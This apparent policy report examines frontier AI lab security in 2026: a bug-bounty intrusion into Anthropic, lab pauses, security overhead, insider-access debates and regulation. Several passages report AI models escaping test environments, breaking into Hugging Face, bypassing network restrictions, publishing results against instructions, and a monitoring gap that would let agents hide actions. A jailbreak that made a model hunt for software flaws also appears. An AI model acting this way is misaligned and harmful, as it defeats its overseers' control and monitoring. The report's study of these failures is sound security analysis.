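In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems under a programme that pays researchers to find and report flaws. Its staff first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems,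 but said that source code and weights were untouched. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so a dramatic result is good for business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and hiding part of what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but described the underlying problem as common across the industry.

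Even on Anthropic's account, the test is strong evidence of a weakness. A company can secure its model weights and still leave the reasoning behind them exposed in chat. Some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI also accessed a messaging system, and thezvi notes that both companies still do much of their work on Slack.

There is no public evidence that anyone copied a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. This is consistent with developers guarding weights better than they guard know-how or the accounts of suppliers and contractors. Anthropic has the longest list, but this does not show that it is the worst protected company, because it invites outsiders to attack it. A competitor that never did so would have fewer embarrassing results to report.

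### How quickly companies noticed their own incidents

In 2026, several AI models undergoing security tests reached computer systems outside the test. These incidents show how long unauthorised activity can continue before anyone at a frontier company understands it, although they were not thefts from the developers.

Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found three incidents itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

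In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar concluded that the company's own monitoring might never have caught the three incidents (Casar, 2026). He asked whether these were the only ones, and which models and dates Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. By 10 September Anthropic had disclosed another incident, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

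OpenAI had a warning and did not act on it in time. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody explained its significance to the people who needed to know. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August incident report. The company needed a rule about who must hear of an odd finding and someone with the authority to stop the test, rather than better sensors.

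A company may notice an incident weeks before disclosing it. Transformer calculates that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to tell the public about another case, in which an internal model posted its test results online against instructions. In the meantime, OpenAI withdrew the model and improved its safeguards. An outsider judging the company by its public record during those weeks would not have known about the incident or OpenAI's response to it.

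Delays in noticing incidents matter for weights because an egress limit only slows theft. The 93 days in the earlier example, for a 1 TB model at 1 Mbit/s, are about as long as Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed. The comparison is harsh because the incident involved test environments, not the systems that hold the weights, where Anthropic says it automatically blocks unusual outgoing traffic. But nobody outside the company can check how well that works, and Casar was still asking whether anyone had been responsible for reading the test environments' network logs.

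### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has prompted a detailed argument over whether the company complies with it. The argument concerns the staff and executives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models.

An outside critic argued that managers at data-centre companies can get physical access to the machines that process Anthropic's weights. With enough support from their superiors to get round supervision, the critic argued, these managers could let a moderately skilled team work on the hardware until it obtained the unencrypted weights. The standard exempts "sophisticated insiders", but it seems to use "insider" to mean Anthropic's own employees. If so, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from theft by data-centre staff, and the critic doubted that it could.

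An Anthropic employee replied that the exemption covered people with authorised access to weights, including some at partner companies. He said most of them worked at Anthropic and that there were not thousands elsewhere. He said the standard did require protection against data-centre staff who had physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

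Version 2.2 of the policy defines sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorised access to the weights themselves. Read literally, the exemption might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, by the critic's estimate, when most readers would expect 50 to 100, so the promise would be much weaker than it appears. The employee preferred a narrower reading, but that makes the promise much harder to keep, because Anthropic must then be able to stop attacks by many data-centre staff.

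Another defender of Anthropic's position argued that the critic had confused physical access to a machine with the ability to read the data on it. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that even its most privileged staff cannot see a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, examined the system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The defender cited this as an example of how any competent cloud provider works.

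The critic was not persuaded. Attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and Anthropic has itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical tampering, which suggests that they don't yet have those protections. The makers of current chips also exclude physical attacks from their security promises, which supports his view. NCC Group's review is still valuable evidence, but it covers only one provider, and it is better evidence of protection against an administrator who tries to log in than against a team that has opened the machine.

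The critic is right about the wording, because a reader should not have to ask an employee whether a security promise covers thousands of people or a few dozen. His stronger claim, that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, depends on how easily a team could extract weights from a running machine, and neither side offered a test of that. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of people it exempts and paying independent specialists to attack a server at each provider.

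The practical danger may be smaller than one would expect from such a long argument. At the current level of capability, the Anthropic employee was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups. The critic accepted that the company might reasonably choose not to defend against a large American competitor, but wanted it to state that choice in its policy. The choice will be harder to justify once a model can do much of the research on its successor, because the companies that run the data centres also build rival models.

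### Why so few known thefts of weights?

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, but there are few known cases of anyone stealing weights. The small number of known thefts is better evidence that weights are safe from some kinds of thieves than from others.

If a criminal had recently stolen a leading closed model and demanded a ransom, or an activist had stolen one and posted it online, the public would probably know. A state's spies, however, have good reason to keep a theft secret. If each successful theft by a state had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that five thefts had all stayed secret. The 10 per cent is invented, but a low figure fits what RAND's experts said about the secrecy of state operations.

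Companies may also know more than they disclose. Transformer quotes a specialist who thinks that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have been reportable under the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that caught a spy near its weights might stay silent for sound reasons, such as a continuing investigation, or for less admirable ones.

Thieves may have stolen few model weights because they had easier options. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If a rival can get most of what it wants by asking a model questions and training on the answers (distillation), it has less reason to risk stealing the weights. The finding warrants some caution because part of the report is classified and the committee is arguing for tougher measures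 against China. But if the explanation is correct, the small number of thefts reflects the thieves' preferences as much as the companies' defences. Thefts could rise if developers blocked distillation, since their weights would become a more attractive target, so it would be unwise to tighten defences against distillation without also tightening weight security.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, has asked the companies for the missing information. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, requesting data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and details of the defences against such theft. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises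 spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Reuters saw the letters. Khanna argued that a single theft could wipe out the American lead over China, and that a country's security had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no public answer is known. How far each intruder got, how long the company took to notice, and whether its own staff or an outsider raised the alarm would be more useful to know than the number of attempts, because a company that monitors its systems well will notice more of them. Some of this information would help attackers if it became public, which is a fair reason to brief Congress in private. The companies could still publish their detection times, which would be more informative to other readers than most of their statements so far.

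## Dividing people, computing power and time between security and capability work

When a company finds a gap in its defences, it has to take people, computing power or time from other work to close it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did this on a large scale, Anthropic mainly by moving staff and OpenAI mainly by stopping training.

### What security costs

Security overhead is the share of research speed, staff or computing power that protection consumes. Computing power is the easiest part to measure. OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this an extra 20 per cent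 burden on aspects of training, which a reader could easily mistake for a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 5 per cent to the total.

Besides the security team's salaries, security work takes up other engineers' time. An engineer who spends a month replacing an insecure old system builds nothing new that month. A delayed launch also costs sales, and customers who go to a rival in the meantime may stay there.

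The time lost to slower access and missing tools is harder to measure. When a researcher waits an hour for permission or has to work without a familiar program, the lost time doesn't appear in any budget. OpenAI said its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

Some of this work also makes models better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a spring 2026 check of the company's reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, some because a model could cheat on them and others because they were broken. A model learns little of value from a broken task, so the repairs probably helped capability work too.

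### Four ways to impose the cost

| Method | How it works | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing budget | Security gets a fixed share of staff and computing power every year | Managers can plan around it, and specialists stay long enough to know the systems | The share may be too small when models improve suddenly |
| Gate | A training run or release needs a successful review before it goes ahead | People who want to proceed have a reason to finish the security work | They also have a reason to press for an easier review |
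| Temporary reassignment | Staff leave other projects until they have closed certain gaps | It quickly brings in many engineers, including those who built the systems | New gaps can open once they return to their projects |
| Pause | The company stops some training, testing or use of models | It works at once, even if nobody yet understands the fault | Each day is expensive, which encourages an early restart |

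Pausing training protects against a misbehaving model much better than it protects against theft. If a model in training keeps breaking out of its test environment, stopping the run ends the danger. But someone can still steal the weights already saved to disk. A pause helps against theft mainly by freeing engineers to improve the defences and by delaying the creation of more valuable weights.

Companies can also combine methods. A standing budget suits buildings and chips that take years to arrange, and a gate can make sure they are ready before a dangerous model is.

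OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety checks before work on a model can proceed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its aspiration is for this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and another before release to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so the people who control the checks all belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it.

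### Anthropic's hardening effort

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, with authority to override other work, including research. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that the company's access rules and monitoring were not designed for, and the company kept adding infrastructure that needed defending.

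About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic has not given a dollar figure for the effort. If each of the 150 engineers spent two to three months on it, the total would be 25 to 38 engineer-years. This estimate excludes the researchers' time and any revenue Anthropic would have earned from the features it did not build.

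The engineers made several changes that would hinder a thief:

- fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default
- internal services check each other's identity before communicating
- staff can see more of what is happening on each machine
- some old configurations and shared services are gone

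These are mostly ordinary security measures that a company could have adopted years earlier. Anthropic had more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 programme by May 2025, yet a year later it still found enough to fix to justify moving 150 engineers. Its earlier defences may have been weaker than they sounded. The company also had far more machines, agents and code to protect than it had a year before. Both probably contributed, but Anthropic has not published enough to show how much each did.

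The exit criteria were a good idea because they gave product managers who wanted their engineers back a reason to help finish the work. They also gave the security team a way to resist if managers asked for them too soon. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

In this effort, Anthropic gave too little attention to evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, and its models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment. The company says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents. Still, moving engineers to security only helps with the problems that the company tells them to look for.

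After the incidents, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or better monitoring.

### Security work that displaced other security work

Anthropic had also planned longer-term research on two ambitious projects, isolated networks and inference verification, and meant to finish the first phase by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that the same people could speed up its general security hardening, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company judged that this would do more for safety than its original plan.

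The decision was defensible. An isolated network is of little use to a company that still has forgotten accounts with access to its weights, and Anthropic already doubted that it could build one soon. But a company that always puts urgent repairs first will never build defences that take a long time to build. Setting a new date reduced that risk, and Anthropic says it broadly met that date.

In its update of 19 October, Anthropic said it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security. It spent most of the effort running real work in these test environments to measure how much they reduced productivity. It also listed the controls it needs and began introducing them, and it expects to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It prioritised other work over bringing physical security to the same level.

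Anthropic has not published how much isolation reduced its researchers' productivity, which would be the most useful result for other developers. Many companies might accept isolation for their most dangerous models if it slowed researchers by 10 per cent, but few would do so voluntarily if it slowed them by half. Full isolation would probably slow work more than Anthropic measured, because Anthropic left out physical security such as guarded rooms and restrictions on devices.

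All of this is Anthropic's own account, including the number of engineers, the exit criteria and the claim that most teams met them. It is more credible because the company admits that the effort missed the evaluations, and because all full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so many people could notice a false claim, but neither fact substitutes for an outside audit.

### When output grows faster than review

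The spring freeze also shows how review can fail when a company produces more than its reviewers can check. Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the number of faults began to exceed what staff could filter or fix. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training.

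In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. One team rebuilt the system while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

Ordinary software teams face a similar problem when AI tools write code faster than colleagues can review it. Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If AI tools double the output to 200, the backlog grows by 80 a week. After 13 weeks, 1,040 changes are waiting, or almost nine weeks of review work. Managers can hire more reviewers, tell people to submit less, or let reviewers skim. Of these, skimming can most easily happen without anyone deciding on it.

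If an AI reviewer can safely approve 60 per cent of the 200 changes, people have only 80 left to check and can keep up. This depends on the AI's approvals being safe, so a sensible team would have people check a random sample of them and stop using the AI reviewer for sensitive code if they found serious mistakes.

The example also shows a weakness in fixed security budgets. A security team that is large enough this year will be too small next year if the amount of code doubles. Tying the budget to the number of changes or agents would work better than tying it to the number of employees, because AI tools can multiply the work without adding staff.

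### OpenAI's two pauses

Soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether that work could resume. In the first week of August, members of its technical staff said publicly that the company was slowing testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

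On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

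On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the pause did not cover all research, training or products.

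OpenAI first moved safety work and alignment work, which tries to make models do what people intend, into the new secure environments. This was sensible because the company needed the results to decide whether other work could safely restart. It also kept the pause from delaying research that might prevent another pause.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model soon. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

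The second pause came less than a month after that restart. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further before restarting. Staff had stopped the agent two and a half hours after an alert, although the August rules required them to pause a run if they could not dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

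OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce it until 23 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Many of its products have to use websites, so it built an offline collection of web pages for training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what improvements would justify lifting the restriction.

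Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or put a bandage on the problem and restart as soon as possible (Exame, *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes*, 2026). Besides repairing the original fault, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the training environment. They found further ways to escape and reach the internet, which OpenAI says it closed. Cutting off live access also removes a whole class of problems, which is closer to fixing the root cause than to applying a bandage, though it does not explain why the models keep trying to get out.

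Outsiders have only partly checked the result. In a separate pilot review, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. In November, the company was also still holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

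The second pause so soon after the first suggests that two weeks was too short, or that OpenAI looked for the wrong faults. But it also shows the company was willing to stop again, and to stop more of its work, when its new safeguards failed.

### Does a careful company only hand over the lead?

In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if it could not protect them adequately. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

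The change removes much of the promise's value, because a company needs a binding commitment when rivals are close behind, not when it is far ahead and can easily wait. If three developers are each within a month of the others, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Each company also judges its own lead, and a chief executive who wants to continue can usually find a benchmark on which a rival looks close.

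Anthropic's argument still has force. If the company stopped for a year and a less careful rival built an equally dangerous model a month later, the world would be little safer. Staff, customers and investment might move to the rival, and Anthropic would have less influence over laws and industry standards. It would prefer an agreement under which all developers slow down together and can check each other's compliance. It plans to publish proposals on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has decided not to.

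This reasoning is much more convincing about a year-long halt than about a few weeks spent closing a known gap. OpenAI was ready to release Astra soon after the August pause. Anthropic moved 150 engineers and froze part of its training system within a few months of dropping its promise, so it was still willing to delay work when it saw an urgent reason. These episodes show that a frontier developer can withstand a short interruption, but they are little evidence of what would happen to one that stopped for six months.

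The argument also assumes rivals will carry on, but companies often do not know what their rivals are doing. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two pauses may well have overlapped without either company knowing. If developers announced pauses at the start, a competitor considering one would have less reason to fear being the only company to stop.

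Competition is also a reason to spend on security, because the theft of a model's weights can erase a lead in a day. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI developers roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If an American company refused to give up one month for better security and a Chinese intelligence service then stole its weights, the company would have protected its lead over domestic rivals but lost a larger lead over foreign ones.

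### A break-even in months

A rough calculation can compare the two ways of losing a lead. If security slows all capability work by 5 per cent, the company makes 11.4 months of progress in a year instead of 12, so it loses 0.6 months.

Suppose the company has a four-month lead and, without the extra security, a 15 per cent chance each year of losing that lead to theft. The expected loss is also 0.6 months (15 per cent of four). If the extra security removed that risk completely, the company would break even.

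In practice, security reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it. Its value depends on the reduction in percentage points, so cutting the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent is worth as much as cutting it from 15 per cent to zero. The table shows how large a reduction would justify different overheads.

| Lead that a theft would wipe out | 5% overhead | 10% overhead | 20% overhead |
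|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 30 points | 60 points | Never breaks even |
| 4 months | 15 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| 8 months | 7.5 points | 15 points | 30 points |

A company and its government may use different rows of the table because they are concerned with different competitors. If the company's closest competitor is American and two months behind, even a 5 per cent overhead looks large. A government concerned with an eight-month lead over China needs only a quarter as much risk reduction as the company does to justify the same overhead.

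The same method gives an upper limit for OpenAI's pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, or about 0.8 months. With a four-month lead, stopping all work for that long would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of losing the lead by about 20 percentage points. Much of the work continued, so the pauses themselves caused less delay than this, although moving work to new environments added more. The pauses were meant to contain the models rather than prevent theft, so the calculation leaves out their main benefit.

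That omission points to the main weakness of the break-even calculation, which is that it counts only the company's losses. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or make a biological weapon, other people suffer most of the harm.

Suppose the extra security cuts the chance of theft by only 5 percentage points. The company avoids an expected loss of 0.2 months but gives up 0.6 months to do so, so it has no commercial reason to act. But if a theft would also harm others as badly as losing ten months of lead, the full loss is 14 months, including the company's own four, and 5 per cent of that is 0.7 months. The security is then worth having, although the company would still refuse it. The ten months are only illustrative, since no one can sensibly express deaths in months of lead, but they show why a company that considers only its own losses will put too little into security.

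Other omissions matter less, and some of them favour less security:

- A company slowed by security loses ground to every competitor, while a theft may help only one.
- Repeated thefts, or sabotage of a training run, would cost more than a single lost lead.
- If a less careful rival overtakes a company that has slowed down, other people may suffer from that too.
- The yearly chance of theft is a guess, since RAND's scores cannot supply it.

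The calculation is therefore more useful for testing an argument than for setting a budget. Someone who says that a 5 per cent overhead would ruin a company with a four-month lead should have to explain why theft is unlikely enough to ignore. Protecting that lead justifies a 20 per cent overhead only if the risk of theft is very high. Otherwise, the case for it has to rest on the harm theft would do to other people.

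### Preparing early, switching on later

Full SL5 protection would probably slow research by far more than 5 per cent. The SL5 Task Force therefore proposes to separate preparing for SL5 from working under it. Developers would now make the arrangements that take a long time, but researchers would face the daily restrictions only after the company chose to switch SL5 on. The switch should take three to six months. Nevo likewise describes one purpose of a national sprint as giving the American government and industry the option of securing their AI systems.

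Suppose that preparing for SL5 slows a company by 2 per cent and working at SL5 slows it by 20 per cent. A company that prepares for three years and works at SL5 in the fourth loses about 3.1 months of progress. One that works at SL5 for all four years loses 9.6 months. These figures are invented, but preparing first saves time whenever the daily restrictions slow work much more than preparation does. A company that prepared but never needed SL5 would have lost relatively little progress.

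The plan depends on several months' warning, and the Astra case suggests that companies may not get it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about the model within days of the latest evaluations and announced it the next morning. If OpenAI had needed six months to switch on stronger protection, it would have had to either stop work on Astra for that time or continue without the protection. A developer with such a plan should set the trigger well below the dangerous capability, for instance when it forecasts that a model will reach that capability within a year.

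Even a well-chosen trigger does not protect the weights that a company creates before the switch. A state that expects a company to move to SL5 has a strong incentive to steal those weights before the move. The company would have to accept that risk or keep its most valuable models off the less secure network from the start.

A company may also be reluctant to move to SL5. SL5 would be most useful when AI systems are about to automate much of the research, which is also when a 20 per cent slowdown would set progress back the most. A chief executive could keep finding reasons to wait. Delay would be harder if the company wrote down in advance what would trigger the move and gave someone outside the research organisation the power to invoke it.

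There is also disagreement about whether such strict isolation would be worthwhile. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said physically disconnecting data centres would require research teams on site around the world, and that he doubted the extra security would justify this. OpenAI's offline training is a much weaker form of isolation, because it is meant to keep models off the internet, not to make researchers work inside sealed buildings. Still, it is encouraging that the company now considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation, since researchers might have expected such a restriction to be unworkable.

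A trial would settle more of this than further argument. IAPS recommends that US agencies and companies run a small pilot of secure systems for running finished models, to find out what advanced security costs and whether it is feasible. Developers could run a similar trial for research by moving one project into a fully restricted environment for a month, with guarded rooms and isolated machines, and comparing its progress with the month before. A company that has never tried this does not know whether it could switch on SL5 in six months, even if it has the buildings and chips ready.

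## Meeting governments' national security requirements

Governments require some security work, so a developer cannot set its whole security budget alone. By November 2026, a company that trained frontier models in the United States and sold them in Europe had to follow state laws, an EU regulation and export controls. To sell to military customers, it also had to accept the terms of defence contracts. The table lists these requirements, including two state duties that take effect later.

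| Instrument | Main security duty | Who enforces it | What it changes in development | Does it name an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the protection of unreleased weights | State attorney general | The company must keep to its written plan and justify major changes | No, only "internal or external parties" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | Staff must assess an incident within days | No |
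| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Submit to an outside audit against the company's own safety plan | Outside auditors check compliance | Teams must keep evidence that controls worked | Only if the company's plan does |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | European Commission | Security must cover the model's whole life, including training | The Act does not; the Code makes the company name its attackers |
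| US export controls | Obey orders about particular models, customers and countries | US Commerce Department | The company may have to separate staff and users by nationality | Foreign nationals as a group |
| Defence contracts | Use cleared sites and staff, and accept the agreed uses | Defense Department | The customer gets a separate model on separate machines | Depends on the contract |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Directors take on more oversight | Not in its reported terms |

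### State laws hold companies to their own plans

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The requirement covers sabotage and theft, by employees as well as outsiders, but sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could plan only for lone hackers and still meet this part of the law.

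The law becomes stricter once a company has written its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The developer must also publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic would probably have to justify a change like its May 2025 narrowing of the ASL-3 standard, though it could argue that a "minor revision" was not material.

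Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers do not have to report every theft to the state. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and studied it quietly, the developer would have no duty under that definition to report it. This is a serious gap because officials would be least likely to learn about thefts by the most discreet thieves.

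New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 mentioned "sophisticated actors" in its security clause, but the final, amended law largely follows California's text.

The Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own plan, but they will change daily work because auditors need records. For example, a company whose plan says two people approve every request for model weights must be able to show who approved each one.

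### The EU requires protection and asks against whom

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whereas the American state laws require a plan for protection. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

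The Act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet the duty. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must write down which attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its models can do. The first two groups are close to RAND's OC3, so the Code points towards SL3 without using the term. The company decides when to add foreign states, although one whose model could automate AI research would struggle to justify leaving them out.

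The Code also lists practical measures for unreleased weights, including encryption, a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. A developer that has followed the sequence described earlier, starting with a search for leftover copies, will already have done much of this.

Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The Commission could therefore learn within a week of a quiet theft that would go unreported in California. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a model with public weights is more capable. This exemption rests on the argument that theft matters little once open-weight models have caught up, but that argument does not hold for sabotage.

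Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act and show the Commission how it does so.

### Export control of weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which placed export controls on certain model weights for the first time. For most destination countries, a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain close allies, and it did not cover open-weight models.

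Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Developers therefore never had to work under a general licensing system for weights. Older restrictions on sanctioned countries, blacklisted customers and military uses remain, so a company still has to check who will receive a model and what it will be used for.

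Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country. An export control on a model can therefore affect the developer's own laboratory as much as its foreign customers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly this could happen.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic received the government order that led it to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the month Fable 5 launched. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone so that no foreign national, including its own foreign employees, kept access.

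A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group.

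The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 look for software flaws. The company says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

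If this account is complete, the order was hard to justify. Anthropic argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release if the government applied it to all developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

However, this account comes from a company with a large financial interest. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and officials may have known something they did not share. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, so a government that waited for proof of harm might act too late.

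Even if officials were right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one, and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to help repair its safeguards.

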